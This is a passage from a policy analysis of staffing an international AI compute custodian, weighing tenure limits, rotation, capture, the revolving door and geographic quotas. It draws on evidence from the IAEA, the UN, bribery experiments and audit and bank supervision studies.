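The first column of percentages assumes that managers don't start looking for a successor until the post is empty. Under rotation, managers know the departure date years ahead and can advertise early. The gap of 20 percentage points between seven-year and 25-year stays is therefore an upper bound, and it shrinks to 15 points with perfect planning. Resignations are less predictable, but they happen in career services too.

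In practice, the IAEA does not seem to get close to perfect planning. If every post turned over every seven years and then stood empty for 38 weeks, about 9 per cent of posts would be vacant at any time. The IAEA had 144 vacancies among 1,334 regular professional posts in June 2023, or 11 per cent, and 199 among 1,335 two years later, or 15 per cent. Both rates are above 9 per cent, even though many of its staff stay much longer than seven years. The agency attributed the increase to budget constraints that delayed recruitment, and some vacancies may be in new posts. The 38 weeks also exclude any time the chosen candidate may need to give notice and move to Vienna, because they end when the agency approves the appointment.

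The remaining 15 points come from learning, so better recruitment cannot remove them. An organisation could have each successor start 18 months early and work beside the person who is leaving, but it would pay two people for that period. If those months count towards the limit, a new person would have to start every 66 months instead of every 84, and the pay bill for the post would rise by 27 per cent. If each person stayed 25 years, the same overlap would add only 6 per cent.

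The result depends heavily on the assumption that newcomers need 18 months to become fully competent. If they need only six, the post has a fully competent holder 84 per cent of the time under a seven-year limit and 95 per cent with a 25-year career, a difference many organisations could accept. If they need three years, the figures are 52 and 86 per cent, so in a rotating organisation the post lacks a fully competent holder almost half the time. Routine administration is probably closer to the six-month case, and the work of a team leader who must judge whether a plant manager is hiding something to the three-year case. This may be part of why the IAEA gave so many long-term appointments to its safeguards staff.

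The example also treats anyone still learning as contributing nothing. Counting a learner as half a competent person raises the seven-year figure to 81 per cent and the 25-year figure to 94 per cent, which narrows the gap to 13 points.

Long-term appointments narrow it as well. If the holders of 40 per cent of posts stay 25 years and the rest leave after seven, the average is about 79 per cent. At the 54 per cent Safeguards had in 2011, the average is 82 per cent. The OPCW and the CTBTO let few people stay past the limit, so on the same assumptions their average would be nearer 71 per cent.

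Another assumption that favours long careers is that staff, once competent, stay competent. The IAEA has long defended rotation as a way to keep staff as technically qualified as their counterparts in national laboratories and nuclear plants. On the figures above, a 25-year career and a seven-year limit give the same result if experts' outside knowledge, when not refreshed, lasts about 20 years after they join. If it lasts less, the seven-year limit does better. If it lasts ten years, a 25-year career supplies a fully competent person only a third of the time.

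Knowledge of enrichment plants or nerve agents may stay useful for twenty years, but knowledge of machine learning surely goes out of date much sooner, so the specialists who oversee AI compute would have to keep learning. The loss of outside knowledge is easier to prevent than the loss of institutional memory, because staff can take courses, go on leave to work elsewhere or learn from new colleagues. But an organisation that spends as little on training as the IAEA did in 2010 would have trouble keeping anyone up to date for a whole career.

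### Does rotation save money?

The IAEA's Secretariat calculated that rotation saves money. Its analysis, which Zhang and Inomata summarised, compared hiring two people in succession for seven years each with keeping one person for fourteen. Hiring two people added €74,000 in costs but saved €150,000, a net saving of €76,000, or about €5,400 a year.

Zhang and Inomata gave only these totals and did not itemise them. The savings presumably come mostly from pay, since a newcomer usually starts lower on the salary scale than a colleague in the eighth year of service. The extra costs may well include recruitment, travel and removal. The Secretariat would probably have found it harder to price the disrupted work, weaker loyalty, low morale and lost knowledge that Zhang and Inomata list among the drawbacks of rotation. A comparison that omits these drawbacks will tend to favour rotation.

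The €76,000 is also a small margin. Suppose again that a newcomer needs 18 months to become fully competent and does half the work of an experienced colleague in the meantime. The agency then loses nine months of expert work with the second hire, and the €76,000 saving disappears if that work is worth more than about €8,400 a month to the agency. (The threshold would be higher if the Secretariat had already included some of the learning time in its €74,000.) The vacancy between the two hires would add to this loss. The scenario also assumes that both people stay for their full seven years, and a resignation after three would mean paying for another recruitment.

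The Secretariat may well be right that rotation is slightly cheaper for a routine post. But for a post that takes years to master, saving €5,400 a year does little to make up for losing an expert halfway through those fourteen years.

The calculation also assumes that the agency can find a second person as good as the first. Zhang and Inomata reported that job insecurity may put off qualified candidates, particularly at certain ages, and that staff may face hardship if they can't find work when they leave. A 40-year-old engineer with a permanent job and children at school has good reason not to apply for a post that ends at 47. Turnover figures don't capture that loss of expertise, because the engineer never joined. The IAEA received an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy between 2023 and 2025, but that average doesn't show whether the specialists it most wanted were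 among the applicants.

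## Does rotation protect an organisation against capture and entrenchment?

Capture means that a state, company or other group controls the decisions of an organisation that should treat it impartially. Entrenchment means that a group of insiders has become so secure that nobody can check or replace it. Both can happen without a crime. For example, an inspector who has dealt with the same plant manager for ten years may find it hard to believe that the manager would lie.

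Outsiders can gain influence over officials through long relationships or the prospect of a later job, and insiders can shield one another from scrutiny. Rotation ends long relationships, though a seven-year limit leaves plenty of time for them to form. It can also break up a group of insiders, provided that those who leave don't choose their successors. But it increases the risk from future job offers, because everyone under the limit has to find another job.

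### Long relationships

No court will enforce a bribe, so a firm that pays one has to trust the official to do the favour after taking the money. People who expect to deal with each other again have a reason to keep such bargains, so rotating officials ought to make bribery rarer.

Klaus Abbink tested this idea in *Staff Rotation* (1999) with students at the University of Bonn. In each of 30 rounds, a student playing a firm could offer a student playing an official a bribe of up to nine talers, the experiment's currency. Making an offer cost the firm two talers, and Abbink tripled whatever the official accepted. The official then chose between an honest decision and a manipulated one that helped the firm but took three talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. Each accepted bribe had a 0.3 per cent chance of being detected, and if it was, both players lost everything they had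 earned. The instructions never mentioned bribery.

The payoffs for a bribe of six talers show why it matters whether the two will meet again.

| | Honest decision | Manipulated decision |
|---|---|---|
| No bribe | Firm 36, official 36 | Firm 56, official 30 |
| Official accepts a bribe of six | Firm 28, official 54 | Firm 48, official 48 |

An official who has taken a bribe earns six talers more in that round if she keeps it and decides honestly than if she favours the firm. If she will meet the same firm again, however, cheating it may lose her the next bribe, and each round in which both keep the bargain earns her 12 talers more than a round without bribery. A firm that bribes a stranger cannot rely on this incentive. Leaving aside the small risk of detection, it gains on average only if the official keeps her side of the bargain more than 40 per cent of the time.

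Abbink already had results from an earlier experiment in which 18 pairs of students stayed together throughout. For the new one he recruited 54 students and matched firms with officials at random in every round. The average offer fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, or 44 per cent, and the share of manipulated decisions fell from 43.3 per cent to 14.3 per cent. Officials also seem to have reciprocated offers less often, although that result is weaker when one compares offers of similar size. The journal version, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004), reached the same conclusion.

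Strangers still corrupted about one decision in seven, even though they had no way of rewarding each other later. Abbink notes that bribery has influenced the choice of Olympic host cities, even though a city and a committee member deal with each other over a single decision. Approval of a training run worth billions may resemble an Olympic vote more than a series of small permits, because one favour could be valuable enough to justify a bribe without the prospect of another.

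Later experiments broadly support the finding, but they differ on how rotation works. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to reciprocating bribes. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and so made fewer bad decisions. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries were more likely to take a stranger's bribe and give nothing in return. German firms anticipated this and offered bribes less often. If firms don't anticipate it, rotation may reduce corrupt decisions without reducing attempted bribery.

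These experiments test reassignment, which changes the official a firm deals with but, unlike a limit on service, doesn't make anyone leave the organisation. If a company applied to the same official four times a year, they would deal with each other 28 times in seven years, nearly as often as Abbink's fixed pairs. On this evidence, an organisation that wants to prevent long relationships should move its staff between cases every year or two, which it can do without losing anyone's expertise.

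A compute custodian could reassign its inspectors and evaluators if it employed enough of them to cover the work. It couldn't do the same with key-holders if all of them ruled on every application. Few companies can train the largest models, so a key-holder would face the same applicants year after year, and only a limit on length of service would end that contact.

### What happens to auditors, bank supervisors and customs officers?

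The best field data come from auditing, because the law forces the people in charge of an audit to rotate. Lennox explains in *Auditor tenure and rotation* that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires US audit firms to change the lead partner and the reviewing partner on each client at least every five years. The hope is that a newcomer will notice what a predecessor had come to accept.

Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, looked for this effect in US data from 2008 to 2014, using confidential records from the audit regulator. CPA Practice Advisor gives the sample as 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms, with 2,385 mandatory changes of partner. On average, audit quality did not decline the longer a partner stayed, and there was little sign that the new partner's fresh look improved it. After a change, the audit firm charged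 less and worked more hours, and both effects reversed as the new partner settled in. Some firms had the next partner shadow the current one before the handover.

*Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States* is less favourable still. The researchers collected changes of partner by hand from company filings, compared them with several control groups, and found no material improvement in audit quality. Their only statistically significant result, which they call somewhat limited, was that a company may be more likely to have to correct its accounts later if the audit followed a change of partner, particularly when the audit firm itself was new to the client.

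These studies don't show that long relationships are harmless. US law limits partners to five years, so the data can't show what happens after fifteen. Rotation could also be working even though quality doesn't jump when the partner changes, because partners who know that a successor will soon read their files have a reason to be careful from the start. The studies do count against the claim that a newcomer reliably finds what the last person missed.

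When an audit firm replaces the partner on a client's audit, it keeps its files, its junior staff and the departing partner, whom the successor can still telephone. When a professional reaches the tenure limit at the OPCW, the organisation loses that person altogether. A closer comparison would be a rule that forced companies to change their whole audit firm. According to Lennox, the audit office of the US Congress concluded in 2003 that such a rule might not be the most efficient way to protect independence and quality, given the costs and the knowledge that a new firm would lack. Auditors, unlike international inspectors, have a direct financial reason to please their clients, who pay the firm's fees. If rotation does little for auditors, it might do even less for salaried officials, although states can put officials under kinds of pressure that auditors rarely face.

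Bank supervision shows more clearly what a second supervisor can achieve. US law requires federal and state supervisors to take turns examining certain banks at fixed intervals. Seru's *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* reports that, when rating the same banks, federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, although both applied identical rules. Seru and his colleagues attribute the difference to the institutions' design and incentives. Because the examination dates are fixed in advance, it is unlikely that federal supervisors simply arrived when banks were in trouble.

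The effect in those banks came from switching to supervisors with a different employer. Replacing one state supervisor with another from the same office would presumably have made much less difference. This suggests that an international secretariat could do more against capture by having outside inspectors or a second organisation review its work than by regularly bringing in new staff under the same managers.

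Customs administrations also move officers between offices at regular intervals. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, cites estimates that some developing countries lose 30 per cent or more of their customs revenue to corruption. Rotation suits customs work because a border post handles many small transactions and one trained officer can usually replace another, which is seldom true of a secretariat's specialists. The inducements also differ, since someone who wants to influence an international inspector is more likely to offer career opportunities than cash.

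### Insider groups

An organisation can escape control without any outsiders being involved. Staff who have worked together for twenty years may defend one another's mistakes and promote people like themselves. A limit on length of service directly counters this, because no group can last indefinitely if all its members have to leave.

That assumes the newcomers are independent of the people they replace. CUHK Business School's *Does Guanxi Among Auditors Defeat the Purpose of Auditor Rotation?* raises this problem in China, which adopted mandatory rotation. Close personal connections, or guanxi, between the outgoing and incoming auditor cast doubt on whether the change achieves anything. An auditor who owes their career to a predecessor is unlikely to expose that predecessor's errors. In a secretariat, departing specialists often sit on recruitment panels or recommend former colleagues,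 and in a small field they may know every serious candidate.

Rotation also strengthens staff who are exempt from it. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined the risk of capture at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures and supervises American banks. The FDIC rotated the examiners in charge of inspections but did not require rotation for certain case managers, who were involved in decisions about the results. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that several examiners described managers who had overridden their assessments of a bank without consulting the team or giving adequate reasons. The GAO first recommended rotating these case managers in 2024 and was still urging it in a letter reported in June 2026 by Starling Insights' *US GAO Urges FDIC to Rotate Case Manager Examiners*.

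These examiners' accounts show where to look for entrenchment in a rotating organisation, though they do not show that rotation would have changed the managers' decisions. At the IAEA, staff on long-term appointments will outlast colleagues limited to seven years, and they are likely to know more about past cases than anyone who might question them. The general service staff, who have no limit, run many of the records and procedures on which newcomers depend. Removing 60 per cent of professionals and keeping 40 per cent could well produce a more powerful inner group than keeping everyone.

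The power to grant exceptions to a limit on service also gives the head of an organisation influence over staff. IAEA staff who hope for a long-term appointment have a reason not to contradict the Director General, who makes those appointments. OPCW professionals can stay beyond seven years for up to three more, but each extra year requires a new decision. A limit without exceptions would remove this influence, but it would also force out the experts whom the exceptions are meant to keep.

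Newcomers can also be easier to capture than the people they replace. A company's regulatory lawyers may have handled applications for twenty years, while the official they deal with has been in post for six months. The official then relies on the applicant to explain how such cases usually go, and the applicant can benefit, without lying, by choosing which precedents to mention.

### The next job

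An inspector who has to leave at 45 needs a new job, and the employers who most want former inspectors are often those the inspector has been dealing with. Critics of the "revolving door" between regulators and industry argue that officials go easy on firms that might hire them. Rotation puts every official in this position, including those who would have been content to stay.

The argument for the revolving door is that it attracts good people. When a US senator proposed in 1934 barring bank examiners from taking jobs in banks, an examiner named Alfred Leyburn told a Senate committee that an examiner "has nothing to look forward to unless he can go into a bank". He warned that the ban would ruin morale, and the senator dropped it. The prospect of a future job may also improve an official's work. If companies hire former regulators for their skill, the way to get hired is to show skill, which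 may mean being a demanding regulator. If companies hire them for their contacts or out of gratitude, officials have an incentive to be lenient.

Both motives probably operate in the same office. An engineer can impress any employer by finding flaws in the locks on AI chips. But a key-holder's job is to say yes or no to companies, and a reputation for saying no is a disadvantage when applying to work for one of them.

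Many international officials expect to return to a government job, and this can put the same kind of pressure on them. The Preparatory Commission that planned the UN in 1945 concluded that staff could not be expected to put the international interest first if they were merely on loan from national administrations and "dependent upon them for their future". A specialist on a seven-year contract at the IAEA need not be on loan, but may depend on their government almost as much if the national nuclear laboratory is the only suitable employer at home.

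### The case of Vladimir Yakimetz

Yakimetz, a Soviet citizen, worked for the UN from 1969 to 1974 and returned in 1977 on a five-year contract, on secondment from the Soviet government (International Court of Justice, 1987). He revised Russian translations, moved to a post in programme planning in 1981, and received a one-year contract extension to 26 December 1983.

The legal yearbook of the United Nations (1987) reports that on 8 February 1983 the head of Yakimetz's office said he intended to request another extension of Yakimetz's contract. Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States the next day, and resigned from his posts in the Soviet government the day after. In November the UN told him that it would not extend his contract. Yakimetz objected that a 1982 General Assembly resolution entitled anyone with five years of good service on fixed-term contracts to "every reasonable consideration"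 for a career appointment. In January 1984 the New York Times quoted a senior aide to the Secretary-General as saying that an extension required Soviet consent and that the Soviets had refused.

The UN Administrative Tribunal, then the organisation's court for staff disputes, rejected Yakimetz's claim in June 1984. It held that renewing a contract based on secondment needed the lending government's agreement. The Secretary-General could have offered him a career appointment without that agreement but had no duty to do so. The Tribunal accepted the Secretary-General's statement that he had given the matter reasonable consideration, without asking when or how.

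The International Court of Justice reviewed the judgment in a 1987 advisory opinion, without retrying the case. The judges found unanimously that the Tribunal had addressed whether any legal obstacle prevented further employment, and by 11 votes to 3 that it had made no error on a question of law relating to the UN Charter. The Court saw no evidence that a member state had broken its promise not to influence the staff.

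One of the three dissenters, the American judge Stephen Schwebel, found no evidence that the Secretary-General had considered Yakimetz for a career appointment at all. Schwebel (1987) recounts in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel* that the Secretary-General barred Yakimetz from the headquarters building soon after he applied for asylum and kept him out until his contract ended. In December 1983, the UN told Yakimetz that it could not put his name forward for a career appointment because he was on secondment. His performance ratings were excellent, but nobody replied when he formally applied for a permanent post in January 1984. Schwebel argued that if the Secretary-General had treated the Soviet refusal as decisive, he had handed part of his own responsibility to a government.

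The dissent is persuasive on the facts, and the majority's answer rests largely on the limits of its own role. But the case is narrow, because it took place during the Cold War, centred on secondment, and had nothing to do with a limit on service. Two days before Yakimetz broke with his government, his manager wanted to keep him, yet he was out of a job by the end of the year. The case illustrates the influence that anyone with a say over renewal has over a person on a fixed-term contract.

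Schwebel also asked what happens when a government puts all its citizens in this position. In 1986 every Soviet national in the UN Secretariat was on a fixed-term contract, compared with 18.5 per cent of French staff, 16.4 per cent of Americans and 14 per cent of Britons. He doubted that people who must all return to government service could ignore their government's wishes, and he welcomed a proposal by a group of experts that no more than half of any country's nationals should have fixed-term contracts. A seven-year limit puts almost all staff in the same position, whatever their nationality, but it will affect people from countries with a single powerful employer in their field most.

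### Do permanent careers make officials more independent?

Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN's second Secretary-General, made the classic defence of permanent careers in a 1961 lecture at Oxford, which Schwebel quotes at length. He argued that an official who will not return to a national career is in a different position psychologically from one whom a government has lent for a year or two. He accepted that officials on loan could do valuable work, particularly on technical or diplomatic tasks, but thought the secretariat would come under serious strain if they made up more than about a third of it.

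Permanent staff also have less to lose by refusing a request, because a minister has little to threaten them with if he or she cannot affect their contracts, pensions or next jobs. They can also work on a case that takes a decade and still be there to answer for the result.

Governments can still put pressure on staff who hold career contracts. From 1953, under an executive order, the US government ran a loyalty programme for Americans employed by international organisations, and a federal court declared it unconstitutional only in 1986. A career contract gives little protection to someone whose own government is investigating them. Career officials also want promotion, and states can lobby for or against them each time a senior post falls vacant. Permanent officials depend on the organisation itself too. Someone who expects to work there until retirement has a strong reason not to reveal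 its failures, while a colleague who is leaving next year can speak more freely.

A permanent contract doesn't stop anybody from resigning, either. Hammarskjöld was thinking of diplomats and administrators whose main alternative was a ministry at home, and the Yakimetz case concerned the same kind of official. A machine-learning engineer at a custodian could leave for a much better-paid job at an AI company at any time. Tenure would weaken the company's influence, because the engineer could choose to stay, but it would not remove it. An engineer who must leave by a known date has to think about the companies well before then, and the companies know the date too.

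Permanent careers therefore seem to protect an organisation better against governments and future employers, while rotation seems to protect it better against insiders. Outside pressure looks like the greater danger for a body whose decisions would be worth billions to a few rich companies, at least in its early years, before a group of insiders has had time to form. The experiments and audit studies don't test that judgement, because none of their subjects had to find a new employer at the end.

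### What departing staff take with them

People who leave a technical secretariat may take confidential facts with them, such as a plant's layout or a company's plans. They also know how the organisation works, including what inspectors tend to check or miss, and they still have friends inside it.

A duty of confidentiality covers only confidential facts, even if it continues after a person leaves, as the IAEA's does. A former inspector can advise a company on what inspectors look for without using secret documents, and the organisation would struggle to prove that the advice drew on anything confidential. Its usual punishments, such as dismissal, don't work on someone who has left, so it would need member states to enforce the duty in their own courts.

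Cooling-off rules bar former officials from taking certain jobs, or from lobbying former colleagues, for a fixed period. This gives their knowledge time to go out of date and makes it harder for a company to directly reward a decision with a job. The right length depends on what the official knows. A year may be enough for an evaluator's understanding of the latest AI models, but details of how the locks on chips work will stay sensitive as long as those chips are in use, and friendships with former colleagues may last even longer.

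The IAEA, the CTBTO and the OPCW require a gap in service before a person can return. These gaps limit unbroken service or open posts to others, but a specialist could in principle spend the gap working for a company that the organisation inspects. Auditing has a similar rule. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* examines China, where an audit partner may return to a former client after two years. Whether partners do return depends partly on the cost of switching and on how desirable the client is. A partner who expects to return has some reason to stay on good terms with the client, which weakens the break that rotation was supposed to make.

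Cooling-off periods also undermine one of the reasons for rotation. The IAEA wants staff to take their expertise home to national laboratories and regulators, and a broad ban on related work would prevent that. An organisation could allow moves to public bodies and forbid moves to companies whose applications the person had judged, but this would not reduce the home government's influence. Where the state owns or directs its AI companies, separating public bodies from companies would achieve little.

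Staff also need an income while a cooling-off period bars them from working. Paying full salary for a one-year period after seven years of service adds one-seventh, or 14 per cent, to the pay bill for the post, and a two-year period adds 29 per cent. After a 25-year career, the same periods add 4 and 8 per cent. Without pay, few specialists with other offers would accept a job that ends after seven years and then bars them from their profession for a year or two. A rotating custodian would therefore probably have to pay, but it could limit the cost by applying the longest restrictions only to key-holders and those with access to the keys.

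## How do geographic quotas shape who gets hired?

Few international organisations reserve posts for particular nationalities. Most "geographic quotas" are targets that recruiters can miss without breaking a rule. The UN Charter and the IAEA's Statute both put competence ahead of geographic spread, but only the Statute also requires recruiters to give due regard to "the contributions of members to the Agency", as the IAEA quotes it. States that pay more therefore have some claim to more of the jobs.

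In 1980 the General Assembly reaffirmed that no post should be the "exclusive preserve" of any member state or group of states, according to Blue Smoke's *Ringfencing and the General Assembly* (2023). In 1986 it again asked the Secretary-General to give nationals of all member states an equal chance. The repetition suggests that some governments still treated certain posts as theirs.

Heads of UN departments have pledged to fill at least half of the vacancies that count towards geographic balance with people from states that have too few staff or none, according to *Geographical diversity*, a UN guide to staff selection. About a third of the people the UN hired from outside for such posts in 2024 (35 of 104) came from those states.

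### The UN's desirable ranges

The UN Secretariat measures geographic balance with desirable ranges. A delegate quoted in a UN meeting summary dated the system to 1960. Each member state's range is the number of posts that the UN regards as its fair share. A state with no staff in these posts is unrepresented, one below its lower limit is under-represented, and one above its upper limit is over-represented.

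The system covers only professional and higher posts funded by the regular budget, excluding language posts. At the end of 2024, the Secretariat had 35,231 staff and 5,127 of these "geographical posts", according to the UN's *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025). Most Secretariat jobs, including those that donors fund project by project, therefore don't affect a state's status.

The General Assembly's formula for dividing geographical posts among states has long given a weight of 40 per cent to membership, which all 193 states share equally, 55 per cent to contributions to the budget and 5 per cent to population. The United Kingdom paid 4.375 per cent of the regular budget in 2024 and has about 0.85 per cent of the world's people, so its share of the posts is about 2.7 per cent.

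| Part of the formula | Calculation | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 40% of 5,127, divided by 193 | 10.6 |
| Contributions | 55% of 5,127, times 4.375% | 123.4 |
| Population | 5% of 5,127, times 0.85% | 2.2 |
| Midpoint | | 136.2 |

The limits are 15 per cent above and below the midpoint, or about 116 to 157. The UN's published range is 115 to 156, so the historical weights evidently still apply. The UK had 141 staff in geographical posts, within its range, but 28 of them will reach retirement age by the end of 2029. If the UN replaced none of them with British staff, the UK would have 113 and become under-represented.

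Contributions account for nine-tenths of the UK's midpoint. India has a range of 73 to 98, and its population supplies over half of its midpoint, although population has a weight of only 5 per cent. The smallest states get almost all of their midpoint from membership. The Federated States of Micronesia, with about 100,000 people, counts as properly represented with anywhere from 2 to 19 professionals, because the UN allows every state at least eight or nine posts either side of the midpoint.

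The formula also counts posts that nobody holds. At the end of 2024, 906 geographical posts were vacant, and others had holders who did not count towards any country's total, such as temporary staff. That left only about 4,060 people who counted, equal to 79 per cent of the 5,127 posts. If the UN had distributed those people exactly as the formula prescribes, the UK would have had 108, seven fewer than its lower limit. Every other large state would also have fallen short. Some under-representation therefore comes from empty posts and would remain even if recruiters had no bias.

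### The dispute over the ranges

At the end of 2024, the UN counted 17 unrepresented states, 31 under-represented, 123 within their ranges and 22 above them. A year earlier, 21 states were unrepresented and 39 under-represented.

Most of this improvement came from a change in what the UN counts. In April 2023 the General Assembly adopted *Human resources management* (2023) without a vote. The resolution enlarged the pool of geographical posts by about a third from January 2024, mainly by adding posts in political missions. Staff already working in those missions began to count towards their countries' totals, and the ranges changed. In the same year, 55 people from under-represented states left geographical posts, while the UN made only 35 external hires from under-represented and unrepresented states.

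The larger pool widened the gap for several big contributors. The United States was 26 people short of its lower limit in 2023 and 113 short in 2024. Japan's shortfall grew from 86 to 122, and China's from 171 to 258. These three states accounted for three-quarters of the 654 people the UN would have needed to hire to bring every state within its range. At the year's rate of 104 outside recruits, closing the gap would have taken more than six years, even if every recruit had come from a state below its range and nobody had left.

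China's representative objected in 2023 to judging progress by the number of states that fall short, arguing that the UN should also consider how severe each shortfall is, according to the UN's *Summary record of the 26th meeting* (2023). Increasing a Pacific island's staff from zero to two improves the count by one, while hiring two hundred Chinese staff might not improve it at all.

The Fifth Committee, in which all member states discuss the UN's budget and staffing, discussed the subject again on 26 February 2026. According to UN Transcripts' *Fifth Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2026), Angola, speaking for the African states, called for a larger pool of geographical posts and for fair representation in jobs outside that pool, however they are funded. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 group of developing countries and China, wanted managers held to account and was worried about the number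 of vacant posts. The European Union asked for proper use of the existing ranges. Israel wanted stronger guidelines to encourage selecting candidates from under-represented countries.

The Secretariat is reviewing the system and is due to present options at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Meanwhile, the UN's 2026 budget largely follows a proposal to cut almost 19 per cent of posts, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. If geographical posts fell by that proportion and nothing else changed, the UK's range would drop to roughly 94 to 127, and its 141 staff would leave it over-represented. But the cuts will also remove staff, so each country's representation will depend on whose jobs are cut.

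### The IAEA's regional comparison

The IAEA compares each region's staff with the region's share of contributions to the regular budget, and publishes no range for each country. In June 2025, it found the Far East 52 people short and North America 31 short. It had no regular professional staff from 72 of its 180 member states.

The method is less transparent than the UN's formula. North America supplied 11 per cent of the 1,136 regular professionals, or about 125 people. Another 31 would raise its share to less than 14 per cent, although the United States alone pays about a quarter of the regular budget. The agency must therefore be applying the budget shares to only some of its posts, or adjusting them in a way it does not explain.

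Regional totals also hide differences between countries. The agency had 62 regular professionals from Austria, where it has its headquarters, compared with 39 from China and 21 from Japan. Living nearby probably makes people more likely to apply.

Member states have given the IAEA two recruitment aims that can conflict. The Statute's reference to members' contributions favours rich countries, but the General Conference, the annual meeting of all members, has asked for more staff from developing countries, most of which contribute little. It also asked the Director General to use the vacancies created by rotation and retirements to recruit them. Developing countries supplied 34.9 per cent of staff in June 2025, up from 32.4 per cent two years earlier, and 46 per cent of new appointments.

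A preference for candidates from particular countries can achieve little if they seldom apply. The IAEA received applications from 118 of its 122 developing member states between 2023 and 2025, but about 90 per cent of those applications came from just 44 countries. The problem is more extreme at the UN, which received an average of 175 applications for each geographical vacancy between 2020 and 2024, of which about one came from an unrepresented state.

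### Do geographic targets lower quality?

A target would lower quality if recruiters turned down better candidates to meet it. The UN's figures for 2020 to 2024 show where in the hiring process nationality seems to matter. The table omits applicants from unrepresented states because the UN selected only four of the 868.

| Candidate's country | Applicants | Share of applicants whom the UN assessed | Share of those assessed whom it approved | Share of those approved whom it selected |
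|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-represented | 38,576 | 22.5% | 7.1% | 50% |
| Within its range | 102,780 | 20.6% | 5.6% | 46% |
| Over-represented | 89,727 | 22.9% | 6.4% | 41% |

Candidates from under-represented states did about as well as others until the final choice, when managers picked them somewhat more often. If managers had selected them at the same rate as all other approved candidates, 43 per cent, they would have chosen about 268 instead of 306. The difference of 38 is less than 3 per cent of the 1,399 selections. All 38 had already been approved, so on these figures the target works mostly as a tie-breaker.

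Assessors may know a candidate's nationality, so they could have been lenient earlier in the process. The UN also doesn't report how well the people it selected went on to perform.

The existing way of judging merit has faults. The UN's *Overview of human resources management reform for the period 2023–2024* (2024) gives several reasons why candidates from under-represented countries had done badly in the past, including out-of-date job descriptions, an "excessive reliance" on years of experience and education as predictors of performance, and an interview style that unintentionally worked against geographic balance. Correcting these could improve both the quality of recruits and their geographic spread.

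Governments also influence appointments when no formula applies. *Who runs the international system?* (Novosad and Werker, 2019) examines the nationalities of the UN's most senior officials over sixty years. Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries had the most posts relative to their size. Diplomatic spending and economic or military power also helped predict which countries did well, even after allowing for the UN's duty to hire competent people. An organisation that dropped its geographic targets might therefore hire more people from countries that lobby well, rather than hiring on merit alone.

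#### When the pool is small

Using geography as a tie-breaker avoids lowering the quality of hires only if the candidates are equally qualified. In the UN's figures, about 20 per cent of approved candidates came from under-represented or unrepresented states. If each approved candidate for a job independently has a 20 per cent chance of coming from such a state, the chance that at least one of n approved candidates does is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

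| Approved candidates for the job | Chance that at least one is from a state short of staff |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

The UN approved an average of only 2.2 candidates for each person it selected. With so few to choose from, fewer than half of all vacancies would have a suitable candidate from an underrepresented state, so managers could not keep their 50 per cent pledge without lowering the standard for approval or searching longer. This may partly explain why they have missed it.

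The same arithmetic would constrain a compute custodian more. A vacancy for a programme officer might attract ten good candidates, but a vacancy for someone who can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities might attract only one. The custodian would then have to hire that person whatever their nationality, leave the post empty or accept someone weaker. Other targets would narrow the choice further. At the IAEA, which has also been working towards equal numbers of men and women, 148 of the 175 people appointed between 2023 and 2025 were women. An organisation with several targets needs a large pool of suitable candidates to meet them all without leaving posts empty or hiring weaker people.

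### Does a balanced staff earn trust?

The other argument for balance is that governments accept decisions more readily from a body that includes people like their own. Singapore's representative, speaking for Southeast Asian states in 2023, said that the staff should reflect the UN's multinational character, to increase the diversity of views and help it carry out its mandates. Angola argued in 2026 that the UN's credibility depends on a diverse secretariat. Australia, Canada and New Zealand also supported geographic diversity in 2023 but put the highest standards of competence and integrity first.

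Some evidence suggests that mixed teams work better in the field. Bove and Ruggeri (2016), in *Kinds of Blue*, found less violence against civilians where UN peacekeeping missions in Africa drew their troops from a more diverse set of countries. This finding is a weak guide to a secretariat whose staff mostly assess technical evidence, because peacekeepers deal with local people every day, and a mission's mix of troops may reflect how much the world cares about a conflict.

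For a custodian, trust looks like a stronger argument for geographic quotas than diversity of views. A Chinese company would find it easier to dismiss a refusal if Americans had done all the technical work, as would an American company if the staff had all been Chinese. Even if it thought the staff competent, either government could distrust their work if it suspected them of giving a rival the benefit of the doubt or showing it the files.

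Trust of this kind can rest on the wrong reason. If a government is reassured because it expects its nationals in the secretariat to protect its interests or report home, geographic balance weakens the independence that staff have sworn to keep. The reassurance is legitimate if it comes from mixed teams making favouritism harder to hide. An organisation can encourage legitimate reassurance by assigning people of several nationalities to each case. This matters more than balancing the overall totals, because even with balanced totals, one country's nationals could run the only unit that understood the chips.

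### Where would a custodian's experts come from?

The best-known data on the geography of AI talent are now four years old. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), from the think tank MacroPolo, traced the careers of researchers whose papers a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2022. It used the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for nationality. On that measure, 47 per cent of these researchers came from China and 18 per cent from the United States. By place of work, 42 per cent were in the United States and 28 per cent in China. Conference papers are also an imperfect guide to who can train or evaluate the largest models, since companies don't publish much of that work.

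Suppose a custodian had 60 specialist posts and the UN's 193 members joined it. The table shows how many posts the two leading AI countries, the United States and China, would get under three rules. It uses the UN's contribution rates for 2025 to 2027, which are about 22 per cent for the United States and 20 per cent for China.

| Rule for sharing out 60 posts | United States | China | The other 191 states together |
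|---|---|---|---|
| Membership only | 0.3 | 0.3 | 59.4 |
| The UN's weights | 7.5 | 7.2 | 45.2 |
| Contributions only | 13.2 | 12.0 | 34.8 |

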